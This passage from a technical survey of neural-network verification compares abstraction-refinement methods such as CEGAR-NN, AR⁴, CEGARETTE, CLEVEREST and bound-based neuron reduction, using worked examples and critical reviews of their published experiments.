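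The averages for search states seem to cover only the queries each tool solved, since weighting the two groups by solved queries closely reproduces the published totals. AR⁴'s average therefore includes 28 queries that CEGAR-NN did not finish. If these were harder than usual, the saving on the queries both tools solved was larger than 21.5%.

It is less clear how much of the saving came from the clauses. AR⁴ always undoes the latest merge, while CEGAR-NN's published method uses the counterexample to choose a neuron. If the baseline ran that method, the two tools also searched different sequences of networks. The searches were also short, and a search with six states can contain only a few splits on any one branch. Unless bound tightening had already fixed most of the later neurons, the published guards could rarely have held except near the output. Running AR⁴ with its clauses switched off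 would have separated their effect from that of choosing a different merge to undo.

Elboher, Cohen and Katz published a journal version, *On applying residual reasoning within neural network verification*, in June 2024. It describes the same method, again built into Marabou. The abstract describes the results as "highly promising", up from "promising" in the conference version, but includes no new theorem or numerical results.

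### Reusing conflicts when the network stays the same

Reuse is much simpler when only the property changes. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) consider series of related queries on one fixed network. A common case is finding the largest δ at which a network is robust around a given input, usually by a binary search that calls the solver once for each δ it tries.

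They call a combination of phases that the solver has shown to be impossible a conflict. A conflict from one query remains valid for a second query under three conditions:

- Both queries concern the same network.
- The second query's allowed inputs are a subset of the first query's.
- The second query's unwanted outputs are a subset of the first query's.

The proof is that a solution to the second query with those phases would also solve the first query with the same phases, because each phase refers to the same neuron with the same value in both. The result requires no conditions on later layers and holds whether a neuron is inc or dec.

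In the binary search, the tool passes conflicts only from larger input boxes to smaller ones. A conflict found at δ = 0.1 is still valid at δ = 0.05, where the box is smaller, but one found at 0.05 may not hold at 0.1. The tool, an extension of Marabou, stores the conflicts in CaDiCaL, a solver for purely Boolean problems. Whenever bound propagation gives no answer, CaDiCaL checks whether the current phases contradict a stored conflict or force further phases.

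Elsaleh and colleagues tested three uses. One was finding the largest safe δ, which they tested on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with a network from the 2021 verification competition. Reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images settled within the time limit from 160 to 185.

The gain was larger when the tool divided difficult input regions in half and verified the halves separately. Each half is a subset of the whole region, so the tool can reuse every conflict it found in the whole. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92 times. The tool solved all 491 queries with reuse and 489 without it. Stored conflicts closed a branch or fixed a phase only 1.7 times per query on average, but closing one branch near the top of a search tree can save a lot of work.

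In the third test, the tool looked for a small set of pixels that by itself guarantees a network's classification of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that the tool could reuse. With reuse, the average set shrank by about 0.5%, from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although after the first 20 seconds the tool tended to find smaller sets sooner.

Elsaleh and colleagues don't reduce their conflicts to the assumptions that caused the contradiction, so a stored conflict can include irrelevant splits, which make it apply less often. AR⁴ has the same weakness, since it saves the full list of current splits whenever a branch closes. This matters more in AR⁴, because one irrelevant assumption about a later neuron can prevent the whole clause from carrying over to the refined network.

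### What changes when the network changes

In the merging loop, the input condition and the limit stay fixed while the network changes. The inequality N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x) replaces the condition on outputs, since any input that makes the refined network's output exceed the limit does the same in the abstract network. The phases are harder to reuse because a merged neuron has no exact counterpart after the split, and a later neuron may keep its name but change its value.

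Some conflicts therefore cannot carry over. For example, on the incoming values (1, 1), the earlier inc neurons with weights (1, −2) and (−2, 1) each have the weighted sum −1 and are inactive, but the merged neuron has the sum 2 and is active. The branch in which the merged neuron is inactive does not cover this input, so the solver's closing of that branch does not justify excluding the case where both original neurons are inactive.

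One way to avoid these conditions is to reuse the order of the splits and prove each branch again. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks whose weights have changed slightly, for example because a developer rounded them to save memory. Its tool, IVAN, starts by checking every final branch of the old search tree on the new network, and splits further any branch it can't settle. It also removes splits that helped little the first time.

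In their small example, a search from scratch computes bounds 9 times. Starting from the old tree's final branches reduces this to 5, and also removing one poor split reduces it to 3. Across their tests, the average speedup was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the method to successive robustness queries on a fixed network, starting each search from the final branches of an earlier one.

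IVAN requires the old and new networks to have the same architecture, so that each split refers to a neuron in both. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes incremental verification in general as relying on the same architecture and similar weights. Splitting a merged neuron changes the architecture, but only at that neuron. A tool could replace each old split on v̄ with splits on v₁ and v₂, keep the rest of the tree and check all the final branches again. It would need no guard conditions, because it would not rely on any earlier UNSAT result. But each replaced split would create up to four branches instead of two, and the solver would have to prove every one.

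## Avoiding spurious counterexamples: stricter queries and attacks before solving

Every spurious counterexample uses up a call to the solver. Two extensions of CEGAR-NN are meant to avoid some of these calls. One raises the limit in the abstract query so that fewer inputs violate it, and the other searches for violations with a fast attack before calling the solver.

### Raising the limit

The basic loop keeps the original limit c even though merging has raised the network's output. Cohen and colleagues noticed that merging sometimes raises it by at least some amount d on every allowed input. If so, the limit can rise by d as well. Their method, CEGARETTE ("CEGAR Enhanced by TighTEning"), finds a safe value for d in three steps:

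1. Compute a lower bound l on the output of the abstract network N̄ over all allowed inputs.
2. Compute an upper bound u on the output of the original network N over the same inputs.
3. Set d = max(0, l − u), and ask the solver whether N̄(x) can exceed c + d.

Both bounds come from passing ranges of values through the network layer by layer, which needs no case splits. After each refinement, the tool computes a new d for the new abstract network.

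In the earlier example of 3R(10x) + 4R(x), with x between 20 and 21 and a limit of 800, the original output is at most 714, while the merged network's output lies between 1,400 and 1,470. CEGARETTE computes d = 1,400 − 714 = 686 and raises the limit by d to 1,486. The merged network's output stays below this new limit, so the solver returns UNSAT on the first call.

To see that this is sound, suppose the original network violates the property at some allowed input x, so N(x) > c. If d = 0, then N̄(x) ≥ N(x) > c, as in the basic loop. If d = l − u is positive, then

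N̄(x) ≥ l = u + d ≥ N(x) + d > c + d.

Either way, x also violates the stricter query. An UNSAT answer to the stricter query therefore rules out any violation in the original network. The loop still ends, because undoing every merge restores the original function. At that point l cannot exceed u, d is zero, and the query has its original limit again.

### What the stricter query can prove

The same inequalities have a consequence that Cohen and colleagues do not mention. Suppose d is positive and the solver returns UNSAT. Then every output of the abstract network is at most c + l − u. But every output is also at least l, so

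l ≤ c + l − u, and hence u ≤ c.

The upper bound on the original network had therefore proved the property before the tool called the solver. In the example, 714 is below 800, which is enough to prove the property.

The stricter query is in fact a weaker test than this comparison. It returns UNSAT only if c is at least u plus the gap between l and the abstract network's highest output. That gap is 70 in the example, so the stricter query proves limits of 784 and above, while u alone proves limits of 714 and above. The table shows three cases:

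| Original limit c | Is u = 714 at most c? | Raised limit | Solver's answer for outputs from 1,400 to 1,470 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Yes | 1,486 | UNSAT |
| 720 | Yes | 1,406 | SAT, with a spurious counterexample |
| 700 | No | 1,386 | SAT for every allowed input |

With a limit of 720, CEGARETTE still refines the network, although it could already decide the query from its own bound. With a limit of 700, raising the limit achieves nothing. The same is true whenever u > c and d is positive, because the raised limit c + l − u is still below l, so every allowed input violates both the old limit and the raised one. If d is zero, the query doesn't change.

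Since u depends only on the original network, it is the same in every round. A tool could compare u with c once, stop if u ≤ c, and otherwise run the basic loop. It would prove everything CEGARETTE can, with no more refinements than CEGARETTE needs, except where the changed limit happens to make the solver return a more useful counterexample.

A raised limit could do real work if the tool bounded the *difference* N̄(x) − N(x) directly, instead of subtracting two separate bounds. Take the network

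N(x) = R(x + 1) + R(x) + 2R(1 − x)

with x between 0 and 1. Its output is always 3. Merging the first two neurons gives 2R(x + 1) + 2R(1 − x), which is always 4, so a limit of 3.5 leads to spurious counterexamples. Simple interval bounds give u = 5 and l = 2, hence d = 0. But the two networks differ by exactly 1 at every input, which would justify a limit of 4.5 and an UNSAT answer. Better bounds on the original network would also settle this small case, so the approach would only pay on networks where good bounds are hard to get. Cohen and colleagues list other ways of tightening the property as future work.

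### CEGARETTE's results

Cohen and colleagues tested the tool on the 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries, allowing two hours per query, and on three networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. For the digits, they picked 30 images and seven values of δ between 0.001 and 0.1. They discarded a query if the network misclassified any of 10,000 random points in the box, and allowed three days for each remaining query.

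They first compared three ways of computing l and u on ACAS Xu. Interval bounds keep only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Symbolic bounds also track how the neurons depend on the inputs, so opposing terms can cancel. For R(x) + R(3 − x) with x between 1 and 2, intervals give an upper bound of 4 and symbolic bounds give the exact value, 3.

CEGARETTE finished 397 queries with interval bounds, 851 with symbolic bounds and 833 with DeepPoly, a more precise but slower method. CEGAR-NN, which doesn't raise the limit, also finished 397. The match suggests that the interval bounds were usually too loose to make d positive, although the interval run accounts for only 860 of the 900 queries.

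The main comparison used symbolic bounds. In each pair below, the first number is for CEGARETTE and the second for CEGAR-NN. The last two rows cover only queries that both tools solved.

| | ACAS Xu | MNIST 1 | MNIST 2 | MNIST 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 6 | 5 | 6 | 15 | |
| Hidden neurons | 300 | 144 | 320 | 224 | |
| Finished | 851 / 397 | 576 / 396 | 718 / 230 | 529 / 595 | 2,674 / 1,618 |
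| Timed out | 49 / 501 | 88 / 268 | 228 / 716 | 167 / 101 | 532 / 1,586 |
| Faster | 115 / 272 | 252 / 127 | 134 / 83 | 263 / 195 | 764 / 677 |
| Fewer refinements | 2 / 73 | 283 / 1 | 133 / 0 | 51 / 6 | 469 / 80 |

(The paper prints 1,506 as CEGAR-NN's total number of timeouts, but its own figures add up to 1,586.)

CEGARETTE finished 65% more queries overall, and Cohen and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the raised limit. The experiment cannot separate the limit's effect from that of the bounds themselves, because it includes neither a control that only compares u with c nor a run of Marabou on the original network. Both would be easy to add. Marabou already contains the symbolic bound method, so it could probably reach a contradiction before its first case split on any query with u ≤ c.

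On the first two digit networks, the results match what a simple comparison of u with c would produce. Where the bound is good enough, the first solver call can succeed, and no refinement is needed. The third network has 15 hidden layers. CEGARETTE finished fewer queries there than CEGAR-NN, possibly because bounds usually loosen as they pass through more layers.

The ACAS Xu results are harder to explain. On the queries that both tools solved, CEGAR-NN was faster more often. It needed fewer refinements in 73 cases and more in 2, and the two tools needed the same number in at least 300 others. The time spent recomputing the bounds in every round may explain some of the slower runs.

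### Attacking the abstract network first

An abstract network that is far too coarse usually has many counterexamples, and finding one shouldn't require a complete search. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CLEVEREST*, therefore put an adversarial attack in front of the solver. Their loop runs as follows:

1. Merge neurons to build the first abstract network N̄.
2. Attack N̄, looking for an allowed input that violates the property.
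3. If the attack finds one, run it through the original network. If it violates the property there too, report SAT. Otherwise refine N̄ and return to step 2 without calling the solver.
4. If the attack finds nothing, call the solver on N̄. If the answer is UNSAT, report UNSAT.
5. If the solver returns a counterexample, check it on the original network in the same way. Report SAT if it is real, and otherwise refine N̄ and return to step 2.

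The refinement step needs only an input at which N̄ is too high, whether an attack or a solver found it. The attack doesn't cause needless refinement, because if N̄ has a counterexample, no solver could have proved the property on N̄.

The attack is again projected gradient descent, starting near the centre of the input box and moving each coordinate by a fixed step. Zhao and colleagues used ten random starts with ten steps each, and set the step size to a quarter of each input's range. If a property has several requirements, they multiply the margins by which the outputs meet them, so the product reaches zero as soon as one requirement fails.

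The three-neuron network shows how the loop works. Its fully merged version is 3R(4x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose the limit is 10 and the attack starts at the centre. The abstract output is 4.5 at (½, ½), 8.25 at (¾, ¼) and 12 at (1, 0), so the attack succeeds after two steps. The original network outputs only 7 there, so the tool splits off neuron 1, which has the highest score. This lowers the abstract maximum to 9, so the next attack fails. The solver then proves the limit in one call, where the basic loop would have needed two.

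With a limit of 6, the property is false and the loop never calls the solver. The first attack stops at (¾, ¼), where the abstract network outputs 8.25 and the original 3.75. Neuron 1 again has the highest score, so the loop splits it. The abstract network then outputs 5.75 at that point, so the second attack continues to (1, 0). The original network outputs 7 there, and the tool reports a real counterexample.

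In both cases, one split removed the spurious counterexample. When one split isn't enough, CLEVEREST keeps splitting until the counterexample is gone. Zhao and colleagues describe CEGAR-NN's refinement the same way, although its published algorithm splits off only one neuron before calling the solver again.

Verifiers that don't merge neurons can use spurious counterexamples too. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes DRG-BaB, which calculates one directly from the linear bounds on the network and uses it to choose the solver's next neuron for a case split, without changing the network's size.

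### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack evaluates only a finite number of the inputs in the box, so it cannot prove a property that concerns all of them. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) likewise states that attacks find counterexamples efficiently but give no rigorous guarantee when they find none.

For x between 0 and 1, the network 10,000·R(x − 0.999) outputs zero up to x = 0.999 and then climbs to 10, which exceeds the limit of 5. Below 0.999 the gradient is zero, so an attack that starts there doesn't move. Ten starting points chosen uniformly at random would all fall below 0.999 about 99% of the time. A tool that treated the failed attack as proof would declare this unsafe network safe.

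CLEVEREST avoids this mistake by calling the solver when an attack fails. Every UNSAT result therefore needs at least one solver call, however good the attack is.

### Using attacks to decide when to stop merging

Zhao and colleagues also use the attack while building the first abstract network. They first attack the original network and keep every input the attack visits as a sample. Then they merge the pair of neurons with the most similar incoming weights, as in indicator-guided merging, and check whether any sample violates the property on the merged network. If none does, they attack the merged network too and add the new inputs to the samples. As soon as any input violates the property, they go back to the network before the last merge.

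This fixes the flaw in indicator-guided merging that left the solver with a network already known to fail. In the three-neuron example with a limit of 10, the first merge combines neurons 1 and 3 and gives a maximum of 8. The second merge raises the maximum to 12. The attack detects this, so the tool returns the previous network, whose maximum is 8. The solver can then immediately prove that the limit holds.

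Attacking each merged network should also work better than relying only on samples from the original network, since merging can change which input gives the highest output. ARVerifier, the later tool from *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, attacks only the original network.

### CLEVEREST's results on ACAS Xu

The first test used 90 queries, two for each ACAS Xu network, about whether the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. All 90 are UNSAT. Zhao and colleagues allowed three hours for each query and tried the attacks separately and together:

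| Where the tool used attacks | Queries solved | Average solver calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (CEGAR-NN, merging to saturation) | 41 | 2.24 |
| Only while merging | 55 | 2.49 |
| Only in the loop, after merging to saturation | 61 | 1.09 |
| Both | 62 | 1.00 |

With both kinds of attack, the tool made one call per query, the minimum for a set of UNSAT queries. On the queries that both this version and plain CEGAR-NN solved, the average time fell from 3,584 to 2,076 seconds. The attacks took an average of 0.26 seconds, compared with about 1,007 seconds for the solver.

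The savings were modest when only the loop changed. After merging to saturation, attacks in the loop made the tool 1.09 times as fast on average, and it was faster on only 54% of the queries that both versions solved. CEGAR-NN already made only about two verifier calls, and no attack can replace the last one. To save more time on true properties, a tool has to speed up that last call, which depends on the size and accuracy of the final network.

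The second test covered the 900 robustness queries. With attack-guided merging in both tools, CLEVEREST solved 877 and CEGAR-NN solved 860. CLEVEREST was faster on every query that both solved, by an average factor of 29.5. Zhao and colleagues found that almost all of these queries are SAT and that attacks settled most of them without calling the solver.

Merging probably contributed little to that speedup. As published, attack-guided merging first attacks the original network and returns it unmerged if the attack finds a violation. CLEVEREST then attacks the same network again and reports the violation. CEGAR-NN receives the same unmerged network but sends it to Marabou, even though the merging step has already found a real counterexample. A plain attack on the original network, followed by the solver if the attack failed, would have been a useful control. Zhao and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN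 already attacks before solving, but they compared their tool only with CEGAR-NN.

The finding also makes CEGARETTE's gain on ACAS Xu harder to explain, because Cohen and colleagues took their queries from the same source. On a SAT query, the original network exceeds c somewhere, so u is always above c, and raising the limit doesn't change the set of counterexamples. Cohen and colleagues don't report how many answers were SAT, but if almost all 900 queries are, neither the raised limit nor the bound u explains why CEGARETTE finished 454 more of them than CEGAR-NN. The new limit may have changed which inputs Marabou returned, and so which neurons the tool split. CEGAR-NN, the baseline, also finished only 397 queries in one paper but 860 in the other, where it had an extra hour and attack-guided merging.

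A third test measured how far the tools narrowed down the largest safe δ at five input points, with four competing advisories for each. The tools had six hours for each of the 20 searches, and each step of a search halves the range of possible values. CLEVEREST completed 3.35 steps on average and CEGAR-NN completed 1.2. An attack can quickly reject a δ that is too large, but confirming that a δ is safe still requires a proof.

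### Wrong UNSAT answers from the solver

In the first test, CEGAR-NN solved 41 queries and failed on 49. At most 21 of the failures could have been timeouts, because on the other 28 Marabou returned UNSAT for an abstract network that had a counterexample. Zhao and colleagues checked every intermediate network with a second sound and complete verifier to confirm these errors. Some developers of Marabou and CEGAR-NN acknowledged the problem and traced it to networks that contain both very small and very large weights.

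Merging can create such networks because it adds up outgoing weights, so an abstract neuron that stands for 50 others may have an outgoing weight far larger than any in the original network. All 90 properties are true, so the wrong answers would have led to correct conclusions here, but without a valid proof. On a false property, the same error could end the loop with a false guarantee.

Marabou's errors may have kept CEGAR-NN from solving some of the 28 queries, so the rise from 41 to 62 may overstate the benefit of attacks. The two versions with attack-guided merging produced no such errors, so the rise from 55 to 62 is the fairer measure of what attacks in the loop contribute.

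Attacks gave some protection against solver errors, since they found counterexamples in the coarse networks before Marabou could miss them. They can't protect the final call, where the attack has failed and the result depends on the solver's UNSAT answer. A safer design would have the solver produce a proof of that answer. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a procedure that returns either a counterexample or a proof that the original query is unsatisfiable, which a separate program could check.

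## Other ways to shrink a network soundly

Keeping the largest or smallest incoming weight when merging neurons produces an ordinary network that works with any solver. But this rule requires a single output and up to four copies of each neuron, and it bounds the output on one side only. Other methods avoid these restrictions and the extra neurons by using ranges of values in the smaller network, or by adding an error margin to its results afterwards. They differ in which inputs the guarantee covers and in whether refinement can make a failed proof succeed.

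### Interval weights

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, allow any neurons in the same layer to merge, whatever their effect on the output. If S is a group of neurons in one layer and T a group in the next, the connection between them carries a range of weights:

w̄(S, T) = [ |S| · min w(s, t), |S| · max w(s, t) ],

where |S| is the number of neurons in S, and the minimum and maximum cover all s in S and t in T. The bias of T ranges from the smallest to the largest bias in the group. In one of their examples, the four weights between two pairs of neurons are 7, 10, 8 and 11, so the merged connection has the range [14, 22]. An input then leads to a range of outputs, which always includes the original network's output.

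The factor |S| is necessary because one neuron replaces several. Suppose an input of 1 feeds two hidden neurons, both feed the output, and every weight is 1. The output is 2, but merging the two neurons without the factor would give 1. In the soundness proof, the merged neuron takes the average v̄ of its members' values. With n = |S|, the members' total contribution to a later neuron, w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, then equals v̄ times some weight between n·min wᵢ and n·max wᵢ. This requires every vᵢ to be nonnegative, which the ReLU guarantees.

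In the three-neuron network R(x₁ − 2x₂) + R(4x₁ − x₂) + R(2x₁ − 3x₂), merging all the neurons with the interval rule gives incoming weights of [1, 4] and [−3, −1] and an outgoing weight of 3. At (1, 0), this bounds the output between 3 and 12. The maximum rule gives the same upper bound but no lower bound. If the first neuron's outgoing weight is 5 instead, the interval rule gives an outgoing weight of [3, 15] and an upper bound of 60 at the same point. The maximum rule gives 28 because it adds the outgoing weights exactly, and the true output is 11.

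Interval weights make it possible to merge even the two neurons in y = R(2x) − R(x), which move the output in opposite directions, but the resulting bounds are very loose. At x = 1 the true output is 1, but the merged neuron's value lies between 1 and 2 and its outgoing weight between −2 and 2, so the merged network's output can be anything from −4 to 4.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal find the output range with a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. They replace each merged neuron's interval weights with two inequalities, one using the lowest weights and the other the highest. A binary variable indicates whether the ReLU is active.

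These inequalities assume that incoming values are not negative, although the merging itself allows negative network inputs. For R(−x) + R(−2x) with x between −1 and 1, the merged neuron has the weight range [−2, −1]. At x = −1 the inequalities require its value to be at least 2 and at most 1, so the solver discards that input. It discards every other negative input too, and reports a maximum of 0 when the true maximum is 3. Measuring each input from its lower bound fixes this, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

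Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested the method on ACAS Xu with 2 to 32 abstract neurons, using 30 random groupings for each size. The solver never finished on the original network. Larger abstract networks gave tighter limits but took longer. With 2 abstract neurons, the upper limit varied by a factor of two depending on the grouping.

They had no refinement loop, but one would be easy to add, and the averaging argument also shows that splitting a group never widens the output range. The looseness of the ranges is a greater obstacle. INNAbstract, a later interval-weight tool, can reduce ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons in total, but Ladner and Althoff (2023) point out in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* that the resulting output sets have a radius of up to 10¹⁷, too large to verify the specifications.

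### Clustering neurons that behave alike

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) compares neurons by what they compute instead of by their weights. It runs sample inputs through the network and records each neuron's values as a vector. It then uses k-means clustering to group neurons with similar vectors. In each cluster, it keeps the neuron nearest the centre, with its incoming weights unchanged, and deletes the others after adding their outgoing weights to those of the kept neuron. A binary search in each layer looks for the fewest clusters that keep the network accurate enough.

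The small network's output may be above or below the original's, so a proof about the small network doesn't automatically hold for the original. DeepAbstract measures the distance ε between the vectors of each deleted neuron and its replacement, and widens the bounds in each layer by these margins. In one example, the verifier DeepPoly shows that one output of the small network is at least 5 and the other at most 4. With the margins, these limits become 5 − 2ε and 4 + ε, so the proof that the first output is larger holds for the original only if ε is less than 1/3.

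This argument has a gap because DeepAbstract measures ε only on the samples, while a robustness query covers every input in a box. For example, the neurons R(x) and R(4x − 3) both output 0 at the sample x = 0 and 1 at the sample x = 1, so ε = 0, and merging them gives 2R(x). For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the merged network outputs at most 3, but the original reaches 4.5. The transfer would be sound if ε limited the difference over the whole box.

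Ashok and colleagues tested the full procedure on 200 images of handwritten digits, using a network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons:

| Neurons removed | Images reported robust | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 48 minutes |
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 minutes |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 minutes |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 minutes |

In the last row, DeepPoly still proved the *small* network robust for 196 images, but the margins were too wide to transfer any of those proofs. Ashok and colleagues suggest using the proof to find clusters with loose margins and then refining those clusters, but they leave this for future work.

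Another option is to deploy the small network instead of the original, so the proof doesn't have to carry over to the original. In a network with six layers of 1,000 neurons, clustering removed 61.7% of the neurons and lowered test accuracy by 0.01%. DeepPoly verified the small network in under 21 minutes but timed out after an hour on the original.

*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar approach, which merges neurons whose centred outputs are nearly proportional over a batch of samples and whose activation patterns rarely differ. It estimates the resulting error. An estimate may be good enough for optimisation but cannot support a proof.

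### Removing neurons by their bounds

Ladner and Althoff use bounds that hold for every allowed input. Let lb(v) and ub(v) be the lower and upper bounds of neuron v. Their method deletes a set B of neurons from a layer and gives each neuron q in the next layer an interval as its bias:

b̂(q) = b(q) + Σ w(v, q) · [lb(v), ub(v)], summed over v in B.

A negative weight swaps the two ends of the interval. The rule is sound because w(v, q)·v always lies within the interval that replaces it. It works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

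For example, suppose a hidden layer has neurons a, b and c with the ranges [0.9, 1.0], [0.95, 1.05] and [0, 2], and the outputs are

y₁ = 2a − b + c and y₂ = −a + 3b − c.

Deleting a and b adds 2·[0.9, 1.0] − [0.95, 1.05] = [0.75, 1.05] to y₁ and −[0.9, 1.0] + 3·[0.95, 1.05] = [1.85, 2.25] to y₂. The reduced network is

y₁ = c + [0.75, 1.05] and y₂ = −c + [1.85, 2.25].

When a, b and c are all 1, the original network outputs 2 and 1. The reduced network gives the ranges [1.75, 2.05] and [0.85, 1.25], which contain them.

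The method chooses which neurons to merge by forming "merge buckets". A bucket contains the neurons whose whole range lies within a tolerance τ of some value y. For example, a and b fit in a bucket around 1 with τ = 0.1. *Static* buckets use values at which the activation function levels off, such as 0 for the ReLU and 0 and 1 for the sigmoid. *Dynamic* buckets use the midpoints of the neurons' ranges, and the method uses a dynamic bucket only if it contains at least two neurons.

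However, the formula doesn't depend on y or on a neuron's bucket. Each deleted neuron contributes its own interval, so deleting a and b separately would give the same network. The loss of accuracy depends on the neurons' outgoing weights and the widths of their ranges, not on how similar the neurons are. A neuron with a narrow range but no partner would be just as safe to delete, although the dynamic rule keeps it.

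### How the reduction works during verification

Ladner and Althoff combine the reduction with a verifier that passes a set of possible values through the network, layer by layer. The verifier represents each set as a zonotope, a symmetric shape described by a centre and a list of directions. Zonotopes require a lot of computation in wide layers, so before processing a layer, the method computes simple interval bounds for its neurons and deletes those in the buckets. It then passes the zonotope through only the remaining neurons.

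The method starts with a target fraction ρ of neurons to keep and finds a suitable tolerance τ by binary search, so the user doesn't have to choose τ. If the proof fails, it raises ρ and tries again. At ρ = 1 it uses the original network, with no extra copies. This refinement needs no counterexample, but it also can't use one to decide where to add neurons.

Freeze, the step in which Liu and colleagues replace a neuron by one end of its range, uses the same kind of bounds but needs inc and dec labels. An interval bias keeps both ends, so a tool can handle several outputs at once without copying any neurons. An interval bias can also be more accurate. Suppose v lies between 0 and 1, q = R(v), and y is the difference between two later neurons that both compute R(q), so y is always 0. Freezing both copies of v sets the inc copy to 1 and the dec copy to 0, which gives y = 1. With an interval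 bias, q has a single value that feeds both later neurons, so an exact solver still finds y = 0.

However, the intervals at different neurons are independent, which can make comparisons between outputs less precise. If a had weight 2 into both y₁ and y₂, its contribution would cancel in y₁ − y₂. Deleting a would instead give each output its own interval [1.8, 2.0], and values from the two intervals could differ by anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Computing the difference directly from the last hidden layer before deleting neurons avoids this loss.

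Like a network with frozen neurons, a reduced network is valid only for the input set used to compute its bounds. Ladner and Althoff can still reuse it on any subset of that set, which helps when a verifier splits the set into smaller pieces. On one ACAS Xu property, this approach kept 61% of the neurons and cut the average time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds.

### What bound-based reduction achieves

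The effect of the tolerance depends on the activation function. Ladner and Althoff tested two networks, each with six layers of 200 neurons, on digit images, letting each pixel change by up to 0.005. The percentages of verified images are relative to those the same verifier could verify on the original network.

| Tolerance τ | Sigmoid: neurons kept | Sigmoid: images verified | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: images verified |
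|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

In the ReLU network, the tolerance barely matters because most of the deleted neurons are inactive on every allowed input. Deleting them loses no accuracy, but it saves an exact solver few case splits, since bound tightening would already have fixed them as inactive. For ReLU networks, deletion therefore mainly reduces the work of computing bounds and solving linear problems, which become smaller.

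Larger reductions are possible in image networks, where neighbouring pixels often have similar values. On three convolutional networks for colour images, the automatic method kept about 10% of the neurons on average. Applying the same idea to the input image of one digit classifier left an average of 28 of the 784 inputs and, together with the reduction of later layers, cut the time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

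### Proofs that a separate program can check

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a proof in two independent parts to guard against wrong UNSAT answers from a solver. One part shows that the reduced network encloses the original, and the other shows that the query on the reduced network is UNSAT. Together they imply that the original query is UNSAT.

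For the first part, the checker receives the original query and the reduced network. It checks layer by layer that the remaining weights match the original and that each interval bias equals the sum in Ladner and Althoff's formula. It doesn't need to repeat the search for neurons to delete, and it can use exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors.

Marabou supplies the second part as a tree of closed branches. It can represent an interval bias either as two linear inequalities or as an extra input variable with a limited range. To save time, the procedure first runs a verifier without proofs and generates a proof only after an UNSAT answer. If the procedure can't produce both parts, it refines the network and continues.

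The worked example contains two slips. The output range should be [−0.25, 0.65], not the printed [−0.05, 0.45], and the Marabou encoding uses the printed output range instead of the bias interval, [−0.55, −0.45]. Neither slip affects the proof rule.

The 2025 proposal describes a design but doesn't implement or evaluate it, and no implementation appears to have followed by December 2026. Its developers expect smaller networks to give shorter proofs, but they haven't measured this. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens the proofs that Marabou produces instead of shrinking the network.

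### Faster provable explanations

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use bound-based merging to find a set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees a network's prediction while the other features vary within a fixed distance. The standard method goes through the features one at a time and runs a verification query to check whether each can be allowed to vary. Their tool runs these queries on a reduced network. If the query proves that the prediction holds, the feature can vary. If it finds a counterexample that also changes the original network's prediction, the feature must stay fixed. If the counterexample doesn't change the original network's prediction, the tool refines the reduced network.

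This cut the average computation time by 41% on handwritten digits, 36% on small colour images and 56% on traffic signs. It also produced smaller explanations under a time limit. On digits, explanations averaged 204 pixels after 100 seconds, compared with 409 for the standard method. Refinement was clearly better than any fixed network size on digits, where the best fixed size gave 286 pixels. On the colour images, refinement made little difference, giving 308 features compared with 311 when 90% of the neurons were kept throughout.

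### Cutting connections in convolutional networks

In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives values from only a small patch of the previous layer. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) uses this structure. The paper's tool, CNN-ABS, removes connections, and then removes every neuron that no longer has a path to the output.

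CNN-ABS starts at the deepest convolutional or max-pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it. A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest value in its patch. The tool computes bounds for every neuron in the chosen layer and cuts their incoming connections. These neurons become new inputs that can take any value within their bounds. The tool then deletes the hidden layers before them, so the solver receives only the later part of the network.

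This is sound because the new inputs can still take all the values they had in the original network. But they can now vary independently, which may create spurious counterexamples. Suppose h₀ and h₁ both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, and y = h₀ − h₁. In the original network y is always 0, but after the cut h₀ can be 1 while h₁ is −1, so y can reach 2. The abstract network can still be used to prove that y never exceeds 5, but not that it never exceeds 1.

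CNN-ABS refines by restoring the incoming connections of selected neurons, along with any deleted neurons that feed them. Because each patch is small, restoring one neuron brings back only a cone-shaped part of the earlier layers, whereas in a fully connected network it would bring back almost everything. The tool ranks neurons by a score such as their distance from the centre of the image or their average value on test images of the same class. None of the five scores uses the spurious counterexample, and the choice of score made little difference overall, even compared with a random order.

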